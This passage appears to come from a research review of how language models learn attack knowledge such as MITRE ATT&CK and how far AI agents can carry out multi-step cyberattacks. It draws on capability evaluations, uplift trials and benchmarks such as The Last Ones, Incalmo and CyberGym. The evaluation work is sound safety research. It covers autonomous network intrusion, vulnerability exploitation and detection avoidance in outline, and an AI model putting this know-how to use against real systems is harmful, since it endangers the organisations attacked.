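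Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions that the training data barely covered. Letting a model retrieve documents reduced its dependence on what it had seen in training.

If this holds for ATT&CK, models should know Phishing very well and a sub-technique such as Junk Data much less well. The open models that labelled real reports did worse on rare techniques, which is some indirect support.

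A direct test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo. For each technique, researchers could count the training documents that contain both its number and its name. They could then ask the model for all 706 names and see whether accuracy rises with the count. None of the ATT&CK studies described so far did this.

The 2022 estimate may be too pessimistic about current models. It was based on growth in model size, but training corpora have also grown enormously, and a larger corpus usually contains more documents about each rare fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, seemed to know most of the main techniques. The best models probably still know rare techniques less well than common ones, but this gap probably affects fewer techniques than before.

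### Copies and restatements

A new explanation of an attack technique probably teaches a model more than another copy of an old one, a difference that counting documents misses. Researchers who pretrained small models on invented biographies found that a model could often recite a biography it had seen in only one wording but fail to answer questions about it. Models that had seen several wordings did much better. Ovadia and colleagues cite similar findings as their reason for paraphrasing security documents. Their own comparison of rewritten and unaltered text also suggested that paraphrasing helps, but it didn't show which attack techniques it helped with.

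The web has plenty of exact copies of the ATT&CK description of phishing, and plenty of explanations in different words. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures, repeats the description's first paragraph word for word. So does the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1566 Phishing Mappings*, which links the technique to other security resources. If these sites also copy the descriptions of other techniques, even an obscure sub-technique has several exact copies on the web, but it lacks the bank warnings, news stories and office training courses that explain phishing in different words.

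A model might be able to recite MITRE's sentence about an obscure technique but fail to recognise that technique in an incident report. Models do worse at labelling reports than at answering multiple-choice questions, which fits this prediction, but labelling is also harder for other reasons. Nobody seems to have tested recitation and recognition on the same techniques.

### Learning a fact in one direction

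A model that learns "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. They demonstrated it by fine-tuning models on sentences about invented people. A model fine-tuned on a sentence about who composed a piece of music could describe the composer when given the name, but couldn't name the composer when given the piece. GPT-4 showed the same failure, and was much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity from the parent. Later work found that training on the same facts in both orders largely fixes the problem.

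ATT&CK links groups and techniques in both orders. Its Phishing page starts with the technique and lists the groups that used it, while a group's page starts with the group and lists its techniques. Incident write-ups more often name the attacker first and then describe what it did. If a model learned about a group only from such write-ups, it should be better at describing the group's methods than at naming the group from those methods.

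CTIBench tests whether models can name the attacker behind an anonymised report, which is the harder direction, and the best models succeeded about half the time. So the reversal problem doesn't make the task impossible, at least for groups with many published reports. Measuring its effect would also require having the same models describe each group's methods from its name. The Grambling State experiment doesn't show how the problem affects identifiers either, because its dictionary taught each pairing in both directions.

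### Joining facts from separate pages

ATT&CK often splits a single action across several entries. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, a hacking group, using a Windows scripting tool to steal passwords from a computer's memory. This procedure falls under three entries, which cover the scripting tool, the way the attackers ran their code inside another program, and the part of memory they read. Someone who read only those entries would have to work out how the three fit together.

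In fine-tuning experiments, models that learned two invented facts from separate documents usually couldn't combine them in a direct answer, though they often could if they first wrote out the intermediate step. They tend to do better with well-known facts from pretraining. A model should therefore answer separate questions about two ATT&CK entries correctly more often than a single question that needs both, and writing out its reasoning should narrow the gap.

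The closest published test is Ma and colleagues' set of yes-or-no questions about the order of events in real attacks. They created the questions whose answer is no by changing the stated order, for instance from "before" to "only after", or by swapping in an action the report didn't support. The table gives the scores of four models that answered from memory.

| Model | Correct when the answer was yes | Correct when the answer was no |
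|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.3% | 24.3% |
| The same model with reasoning training from DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 44.3% |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 76.1% | 63.0% |

Three of the four models agreed with most of the sequences they saw, right or wrong. If the test had included only yes questions, they would have seemed to know a lot about how attacks unfold. Only o3-mini got more than half of the no questions right, but it made more mistakes on the yes questions. Ma and colleagues then gave the models an outline of the rest of the attack. On the no questions, this raised the two Llama-based models' scores substantially and o3-mini's slightly, but GPT-4o's fell to 27.0%.

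These results fit the prediction that models struggle to join steps, but a tendency to agree with the user would produce the same pattern. The answer key also has a weakness, because the researchers put the events in a logical order based on ATT&CK's tactics, and they may have happened in a different order. The models tested are also old. A better test would check that a model knew each fact before asking it to combine them.

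### Facts and working methods

The findings so far mostly concern facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether models learn methods in the same way. The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple maths questions, such as what the slope between two points is. The researchers then estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had contributed to each answer.

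The obvious method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changed, which nobody could afford to do 5 million times. Ruis and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

Influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its error on document x, and f(θ) is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer. ∇ is the slope, or how each quantity changes when the parameters change slightly. H measures how the slope of the training error changes, which corrects for the model being more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. A document gets a positive score if learning from it makes the answer more probable. A score of 1 means the answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable. H is too large to calculate exactly for these models, so the researchers approximated it. They also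 adjusted the scores for how much information each answer contained.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For the maths questions, it appeared there 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though many of the intermediate results were elsewhere in the sample.

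The influential documents for maths tended to show a method instead. For each of the 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or equations. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. Most factual questions had no such overlap. The models also relied less on any single document for maths than for facts, and this difference was greater in the larger model. Ruis and colleagues note that Grosse and others, who had earlier studied models of up to 50 billion parameters, also found that larger models drew on more abstractly related text.

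Naming the technique that T1566 refers to is like the factual questions, because the model needs to have seen a document that contains the answer. Working out why a program failed to connect to a server is more like the maths questions, because the details differ every time but the same method works. If this comparison is right, ATT&CK and incident write-ups should mainly supply names, categories and histories, while manuals, source code and technical forums supply much of the ability to work through a problem. StackExchange posts were about ten times as common among the most influential documents for the maths questions as would be expected by chance. People also use such forums to describe errors and how they fixed them, which ATT&CK's entries leave out.

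Nobody has tested this prediction on attack techniques. Ruis and colleagues studied very simple maths, and each mathematical method helped only with questions of the same type. They ignored the effect of fine-tuning data. They also examined only a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it, though the researchers consider this unlikely. Applying their analysis to security questions could show whether MITRE's pages influence answers about a technique's name more than answers about how to diagnose a network fault.

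Models may learn some of their ability to follow a procedure from data that isn't about any subject. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses "procedural" in a different sense, for abstract, structured data with no real-world content. At several model sizes, training on such data first improved how well models later learned from ordinary text, code or mathematics.

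## What lies between knowing a technique and carrying out an attack?

An attacker has to apply general techniques to a particular network that no public text describes, and get many steps right in a row. Language models could pass written tests about attacks well before they could do this. Most models that researchers tested on practice networks in 2024 and 2025 got stuck early. By May 2026, the best models could sometimes finish a 32-step attack on their own, although nobody was defending the network.

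### What an attacker needs besides knowledge

The 2017 break-in at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, is easy to summarise and much harder to repeat. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, describe it in a few sentences. The attackers used a known flaw to take over two web servers, found passwords stored as plain text on one of them, used those to get into the database servers, and copied data from 48 databases. A model could remember all of this, along with ATT&CK's entry for each technique. To do the same to another company, it would also have to:

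- Find out what is on the network, including which computers exist, what they run and which can connect to which. Programs that replay ATT&CK techniques usually skip this part. According to *ARENA* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, they rely on a person to enter the addresses, passwords and file locations.
- Choose among several possible moves. When Singer and colleagues' own system attacked a copy of the Equifax network, it first took over a web server that led nowhere, and only then tried the other one.
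- Operate the tools. A command that is nearly right often fails completely.
- Keep track of results. A password from one computer may only become useful much later, on a different one.
- Recover from errors, which means working out whether a step failed because of a typing mistake or because the whole idea was wrong.
- Avoid detection. Scans, failed logins and large transfers can all set off alarms, so the quickest way through a network may also be the noisiest.

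These demands are hardest to meet together, which is why *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) uses lateral movement as a test. In lateral movement, an intruder spreads from one computer to others. The intruder has to explore, get passwords, gain higher privileges and check each result, and each of these steps depends on the others.

Human attackers have often divided the work of an attack. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes MITRE's researchers as writing that large operations have historically needed highly educated operators, teams from several disciplines and a sponsor with plenty of resources. A single AI agent has to cover most of those roles itself.

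### Thirty-two steps in a row

Suppose an attack has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps, and any failure ends the attack. The attack then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 32 steps and a 95% chance of success at each, that is 0.95³², or about 19%.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Average steps completed before a failure or the end | Chance of finishing with one retry per step |
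|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | 99.7% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail about four attacks in five, even though 95% looks nearly perfect as a score on a written test. Raising that rate to 99% would make the agent succeed almost four times as often, so a slight improvement at single steps can take a model from rarely finishing an attack to usually finishing it.

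The steps of a real attack depend on one another, so multiplying an agent's scores from separate tests of each step doesn't reliably give its chance of completing the attack. The product is exact only if each number is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier ones have succeeded. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* notes that the same command can succeed or fail because of small differences in the target, such as its software version or security policy. An early failure can also invalidate every later stage.

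Failures may also have a common cause. An agent that misunderstands how a network is divided will probably fail at many steps in the same run, while one that understands it may complete them all. If a single failed step ends an attack, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps on average could finish 95% of its attacks, if all its failures fall in the other 5%, or none, if every attack includes at least one failure. Most networks offer more than one route, though, so a failed step may only delay the attack.

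The last column of the table assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. This is reasonable if the first attempt failed by bad luck, such as a dropped connection. But if an agent fails 5% of steps, and half of those failures come from a wrong assumption that it never checks, retries could not raise its success rate above 97.5% per step, or 44% for the whole attack.

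### Agents that had a plan and still got stuck

Agents do make this kind of useless retry. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested six models on two lateral-movement attacks in a practice network. An expert in attack testing had first carried out both attacks by hand. In one version of the test, the agent received the expert's ordered list of subtasks, with a way to check each one. In the second, it wrote its own list, and in the third it got only the goal and had to explore.

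The expert's list is more useful than most incident write-ups because it was written for the network the agent was attacking. Even so, no agent with the list reached the last three of the ten subtasks in the second scenario.

Five other language models then read the log of each agent's best run and judged what had gone wrong. The table shows how many times they judged that an agent never meaningfully changed its approach after a failure. It covers GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

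| What the agent received | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's list of subtasks | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The goal, from which it wrote its own list | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The goal and what it could find out from its starting point | 20 of 20 | 12 of 15 |

One recurring mistake was assuming that a login for one part of the network would work in another. When it didn't, the agent tried the same login with a different tool. The agent may have seen this as a new attempt, but the login was still for the wrong part of the network.

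Another problem was checking whether each step had worked. A second copy of the same model did this, and it sometimes counted a step as successful merely because a file had been created or a program had started. The agent then moved on without the access it needed for the next step.

Some agents did recover. In the first scenario, Opus 4.5 wrote its own list, failed to extract any passwords, then switched to password spraying (trying a few likely passwords on many accounts) and reached the goal. Knowing a second technique helped only because the agent recognized that the first would not work.

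In the first scenario, the expert's list seemed to shift the agents' main difficulty from planning to carrying out the actions. That would make sense if a written account can supply a plan but not the skill to follow it. The second scenario showed roughly the opposite, though, with more planning problems when agents had the list. At least four of the five judges agreed on the main cause for only 12 of the 23 runs, and no human experts checked their answers.

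Lohrasbi and colleagues used only the best run for each model and setting, so typical runs probably went worse. But the models date from late 2025, and newer ones may recover from errors better.

### High test scores and simulated networks

The OCCULT project gave models a written test, on which DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90%, and also tested models as agents in CyberLayer, MITRE's detailed simulation of a network. Kouremetis and colleagues report that Meta's Llama models and Mistral's Mixtral models did much better in the simulation than earlier models.

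The trade-press article *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, from Cyber Security News, reports that Llama 3.1 70B reached its goal in 8 steps in one lateral-movement test, while Cohere's Command R+ took 34. Llama left 32 traces and Command R+ left 200. GBHackers, another trade publication, reports that an agent choosing at random needed 130 steps. If these figures are right, Llama was choosing sensible moves rather than reaching the goal by chance.

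This is limited evidence of a gap between knowledge and action, because the best-known results, DeepSeek-R1's written score and Llama's 8 steps on a network, are for different models. They don't show how one model's knowledge compares with what it can do. The results may also depend heavily on the network. Singer and colleagues tested ten models on ten networks of their own, using an approach similar to one of OCCULT's case studies, and none of the models got even partway to its goal.

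*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested a model as an agent in 85 runs against a Windows computer. The model efficiently found which services were running but couldn't use that information to gain access. It sometimes identified a vulnerability but then struggled to choose and apply a way to exploit it.

### Handing the commands to other software

The *Incalmo* study separates planning from execution more clearly. Singer and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 practice networks with 22 to 50 computers each. Some resembled the networks in real break-ins, including Equifax's. An agent had five attempts at each network and succeeded if it got at least one important file or computer in any attempt.

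The best unaided system, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions that the researchers had written with a security expert, succeeded on only 3 of the 40 networks. In ten networks that the researchers examined more closely, between 47% and 90% of the unaided systems' commands were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. Even when a task was relevant, the systems often used the wrong commands for it.

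In some of these mistakes, the model seemed to know a technique but not how to apply it. PentestGPT, a system that advises a human operator, often suggested deleting the command history on the attacker's own computer. Covering one's tracks is a real attack technique, but there was no reason to use it there. In another run, it found a web server and recommended looking for vulnerabilities without suggesting how, which is about as much help as a general description of the technique would give.

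The agents also had trouble keeping track of what they had found. One run used 108 commands, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. The agent had to keep all this text in its context while deciding what to do next. Singer and colleagues think such clutter probably made it harder to stick to a plan.

Incalmo is a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses from five general tasks: scan a network, move to another computer, gain higher privileges, search for information, or copy data out. Ordinary programs written by people then carry out the task. Other parts of Incalmo record what the agent has found and work out possible routes through the network.

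| Setup | Networks on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, unaided | 3 of 40 |
| Sonnet 4 with Incalmo | 37 of 40 |
| Ten models choosing from 19 smaller ready-made actions | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 3.5 both planning and carrying out all five tasks | 0 of 3 |

Singer and colleagues based the five tasks on the stages in ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain. At that level, even small models knew enough to plan an attack, or learned enough from Incalmo's instructions. Ten models, including Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, each succeeded on six to nine of ten networks. This fits the idea that models lacked the ability to apply techniques more than general knowledge of them.

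The third row of the table suggests that writing correct commands wasn't the only obstacle. The 19 smaller actions were ready-made, so a model didn't need to write commands, but it still couldn't combine the actions into an attack. The last row is weaker evidence, since the researchers allowed only ten exchanges per task to limit the cost. When a language model took over just one of the five tasks, the system could still succeed on all three networks, depending on which task.

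Besides translating plans into commands, Incalmo suggested attack routes and had working methods for exploiting known flaws. Anthropic says of an earlier version that some of its tools were built with the test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. The measure of success was also lenient. Sonnet 4 with Incalmo got every important file or computer on only 9 of the 40 networks, often because the model stopped after finding one.

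The unaided results are now an outdated guide to what models can do. The strongest models tested included Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because safeguards blocked the attacks.

### From advising people to acting

A model that can't carry out an attack might still help a person do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a trial of this. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues recruited 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical experience, and randomly assigned half of them to work with AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attacks, each of which they had to complete from start to finish.

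AI made little clear difference to whether people completed attacks. The gains were generally not statistically significant at any skill level, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

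The 18-point gain with AI wasn't statistically significant, but it could be a real effect that the trial was too small to confirm. Each half of the trial had only about 78 people, with fewer at each skill level. Half of the people with AI also had at least one request refused, which probably reduced how much it helped them.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them better at every stage. This is roughly what we would expect if a chatbot can explain a technique but the user still has to operate the tools and understand the errors.

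RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The agents were Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, used through Claude Code, a program that lets the models run commands themselves. They solved every challenge, each in under an hour, at a total cost of less than US$20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and had to step in only when a program stopped responding.

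People in the earlier study had up to eight hours and access to some of the best chatbots of August 2025. The second study used newer models and had them act directly instead of advising someone. Running the older models as agents on the same challenges would show how much each change mattered. One agent also benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the target.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. For challenges like those in the trial, a person no longer needs to know the techniques or how to use the tools. That is a large change from the first study, but the challenges were still capture-the-flag exercises on systems that no one was actively defending.

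### The UK institute's 32-step attack

AISI has a more demanding test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

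The simple arithmetic fits Opus 4.6 fairly well. An agent with 95% reliability per step would complete about 15 steps on average, close to Opus's 16. It would also finish about one attack in five, whereas Opus finished none in ten runs. But such an agent would finish none of ten runs about 12% of the time, so Opus's results don't rule out 95% reliability.

The fit is worse for Mythos Preview. To finish 30% of its runs, it would need about 96.3% reliability at every step, and its unfinished runs would then end after an average of 12 steps, but they averaged about 18. Perhaps it handled the early steps very reliably and then got stuck at a few difficult points later, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

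AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The improvement from 3 to 6 may be due to chance, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But two companies' models could now complete an attack that no model had completed before April.

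The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's other practice network, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer network, so its failure to finish was poor evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems.

These models have nearly reached the limit of AISI's tests of single skills. AISI estimates that six of the tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit for the 32-step network attack was forty times higher, at 100 million tokens, but the newer version still failed four times in ten. The network attack is longer, which may explain part of the difference, but combining skills still seems harder than using them one at a time.

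On the 32-step network, models were still making progress as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects they would do better with more. An attacker willing to pay for longer runs might get further than these results suggest.

Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the new model as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI also reports that sceptics question how unusual the first Mythos was, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. If they are right, the first Mythos was less exceptional than it seemed, but the ability to finish such attacks was also more widespread.

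### What the practice networks leave out

AISI's networks have no active defenders, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alert. The agent also starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to deceive an employee or break in from outside. The Last Ones therefore leaves out the beginning of an end-to-end attack, as strictly defined. *Incalmo*'s networks and the one that Lohrasbi and colleagues used had no active defenders either.

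Defenders could change the results a great deal, because retries that are harmless on an undefended network would give them more chances to catch the agent. If each of the 108 commands in the unaided *Incalmo* run had a 1% chance of alerting someone who then shut the agent out, the agent would get through all of them unnoticed only 34% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per command, it would get through 90% of the time. Nobody has published the real figure for these agents, and it must vary greatly between companies.

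The lack of defenders in a test matters less if the real target has hardly any. AISI describes its practice networks as small and undefended, and many real organisations probably aren't much better protected. After the first Mythos test, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to future tests. Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

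Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has tried to build some of this into a benchmark called *CyScenarioBench*, which includes monitoring tools that respond to what the agent does and simulated employees who vary in how easily they can be fooled. Its designers study real incidents, identify the decisions the attackers faced, and build new networks with similar choices. They keep the networks private so that a model can't have learned the solutions in training.

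The benchmark has three levels. A model might have to write one piece of code at the first level, follow one branch of an attack through several steps at the second, and carry out a whole campaign with several possible routes at the third. Comparing the levels would show how much less capable a model is when it has to combine tasks. Irregular also records whether the model takes a wrong branch, loses track of the situation or fails to fix its own errors.

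Irregular says models commonly do well on single tasks but fail to combine them, though it gives no scores to support this. It argues that single-task tests therefore underestimate the risk. The opposite seems more likely, since tests that miss these failures would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Single-task tests could still underestimate the risk by missing a model's ability to guide a beginner through a whole attack.

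Even this benchmark only approximates a real network. Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce real defenders or employees, and that the benchmark still measures accumulating errors coarsely and doesn't yet fully cover attacks by several agents working together.

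## Does the ability to carry out attacks depend on these texts?

The strongest models probably don't need catalogues such as ATT&CK to carry out attacks. Worked solutions to practice exercises may matter more, and giving the model a short description of the flaw it is attacking helps a great deal. The evidence comes mostly from tests on single vulnerabilities and exercises. Nobody seems to have removed security texts from a model's training corpus and then tested how well the model attacks a network. The best removal experiments concern biology and medicine.

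### Four possible sources of the ability

A model that can take over a practice network could have gained that ability in at least four ways, which lead to different predictions.

| Source of the ability | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Public attack texts | The model repeats what it read about earlier attacks | Better results on flaws that people described before the knowledge cutoff |
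| General skill in coding and reasoning | The model understands software well enough to work out how it breaks | Better attacks whenever programming and reasoning improve, without extra security text |
| Practice with tools | Reinforcement learning strengthened whatever worked in earlier attempts | Better attacks after practice, with nothing new to read |
| Lookup | The model finds what it needs while it works | A large gain from supplying a description, whatever the cutoff |

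All four could be true at once, and they can depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only attempts that succeed, and a model may never try a method it hasn't read about.

The timing of recent progress is a reason to doubt that the frameworks explain much of it. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before Mythos Preview. ATT&CK had been public for about nine years by then, and GPT-4 could already answer many questions about it. ATT&CK has grown since, but not in a way that would take a model from beginner tasks to a 32-step attack. Larger models retain more of the same text, which may account for part of the improvement. We also can't tell from the timing whether models would have reached this point without any attack texts.

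### Vulnerabilities from before and after the cutoff

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do better on vulnerabilities they could have read about. The benchmark has 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the old version of the program and not the repaired one, so an agent can't succeed by triggering a different flaw.

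The researchers split the vulnerabilities by each model's knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Success before the cutoff | Success after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Only GPT-4.1 did better on the older vulnerabilities, and that difference could be due to chance (p was 0.11 or 0.13, depending on the statistical test). So these models were probably not succeeding mainly by recalling published reports. But the newer groups are small, so the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are still compatible with an advantage of about six points on older vulnerabilities, which would be half of its success rate.

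The comparison also can't measure what a model learned about methods. All the flaws in CyberGym are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and people have written about such errors for decades. What a model learned from reading many accounts of them would help it equally with flaws disclosed before and after its cutoff.

In another version of the test, GPT-4.1 got the source code but no description. Memory of old reports should help most here, because the agent has no other guide to where the flaw is. GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of all cases, and in 3.5% (5 of 142) of cases where the vulnerability was disclosed after its cutoff. These results show no sign of a difference, though five successes are too few to rule one out.

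Wang and colleagues then ran agents on the latest versions of 431 projects to look for unreported flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. Agents had already found another 9 by accident during the main test. The models can't have recalled reports of these flaws, because none existed, but they may well have learned from other reports what such flaws look like.

### What a short description adds

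The best-known result on lookup comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024), which tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 real vulnerabilities that were public but that many systems might not yet have patched. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given a description of each flaw, mostly from the CVE catalogue, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the descriptions.

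The 87% figure counts a vulnerability as exploited if the agent succeeded in any of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven vulnerabilities that were newer than its training data, so it can't have relied on memorized reports about them. It also exploited all four older ones, but four cases are too few for a useful comparison.

Fang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without a description. It identified the right vulnerability in a third of cases but exploited only one of the five it had identified. A description therefore seems to have helped with more than finding the flaw. It may have given the agent details it needed later, or kept it from using up its limited steps on other ideas.

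The agent could search the web in this experiment. The description gave it terms to search for, so it might have found a published exploit for the flaw. The 87% result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could use what it was given or could find, but weaker evidence that it could work out an exploit from a description alone.

An earlier study by the same group gave agents documents about hacking websites. Performance fell dramatically when the agents lacked the documents or a detailed prompt, according to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025). The effect was smaller in CyberGym, where descriptions with a median length of 24 words raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 3.5% to 9.4%. Adding a record of where the program crashed, or the fix itself, raised it further.

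These descriptions identify a particular flaw in a particular program, and often its approximate location, whereas ATT&CK's entries are general. GPT-4 could not have learned from the entry for Exploit Public-Facing Application which part of any of the 15 systems to attack.

GPT-4 failed without descriptions of the vulnerabilities, but later systems no longer need them to succeed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which teams of agents exploited vulnerabilities that had not yet been published. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, develop exploits for them and combine the exploits into a complete attack. A description presumably still saves such a model time.

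Benchmarks have had to change accordingly. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. It also tests whether agents can find a flaw on their own and then repair it.

### Turning write-ups into practice

The best direct evidence that public texts can improve attack skills comes from exercise walkthroughs. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 walkthroughs, covering 4,610 capture-the-flag challenges, for *Cyber-Zero*. Most of the original practice systems were no longer available, so the researchers had a language model imitate them.

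One copy of the model DeepSeek-V3 played a contestant, who saw the challenge but not the solution. Another copy, which had the walkthrough, played the computer. It made up a plausible response to each action and could give a small hint if the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept only sessions in which the contestant found the right answer, then removed any with faulty formatting or a poor match to the walkthrough. This left 9,464 records that read like someone solving a challenge step by step, including mistakes.

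Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned several models on these records, after excluding walkthroughs for the competitions that the tests came from. The table gives the results for the largest Qwen3 model among them, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Test | Challenges | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, school level | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench, university level | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
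| Cybench, professional level | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% |

Training on records made from public text clearly helped the model solve new challenges, but it is much less clear that the information in the walkthroughs was responsible. Every record contains reasoning from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model than the ones Zhuo and colleagues were training. The best fine-tuned model performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to imitate that model.

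The number of records per walkthrough also mattered. With one record for each challenge, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 5.7% of the university-level tasks, and with three it solved 9.9%. The walkthroughs were the same, so the extra gain came from training on more ways of working through them, or just from more training. The variety of challenges helped as well. When the researchers used only a tenth of them, the same model did slightly worse on the school-level test than before training.

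Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test software, because the training records had the same layout as the program used to test the models. One model built for software engineering solved nothing before training because it failed to follow the instructions, and solved 16.7% afterwards. It had probably learned how to format its answers as well as some security. Mayoral-Vilches cites PIPE, a study of 16 other test environments, in which agents trained on such records performed much worse after small changes to the interface.

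Without a comparison to models trained on the walkthroughs as plain text, it is unclear how much the conversion into actions added. The walkthroughs were also solutions to exercises. Incident write-ups would give a model far less to imitate, because they mostly leave out the attacker's reasoning.

Practice can also improve a model without any walkthroughs. Mayoral-Vilches summarises two such experiments. In one, Llama 3.1 8B trained by reinforcement learning on program-generated cryptography exercises. Its success rate, with eight attempts at each exercise, rose from 35% to 88%. In the other, a model with only 4 billion parameters learned to gain higher privileges on a Linux computer, first from 1,000 recorded attempts and then by practising on generated systems. On 12 scenarios kept out of training, it reached 95.8%, within two percentage points of Claude Opus 4.6.

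A program had generated the exercises, so no one had published solutions to them. Both models still began with whatever they had learned from the web, and each became good at one narrow task. But they improved greatly through practice, without needing a new description of an attack.

### General skill and the developers' accounts

Models built for software engineering do poorly at attacks, which suggests that attacking takes more than programming skill. Wang and colleagues tested three such models that do well on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and none solved more than 2.0% of CyberGym. Zhuo and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model trained for software engineering solved 12.7% of their challenges, while a general Qwen model of the same size solved 23.2%.

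However, these models are small and narrowly trained. Fine-tuning on one kind of programming task may have made them worse at other tasks, so their failure is weak evidence about broad programming skill in a frontier model.

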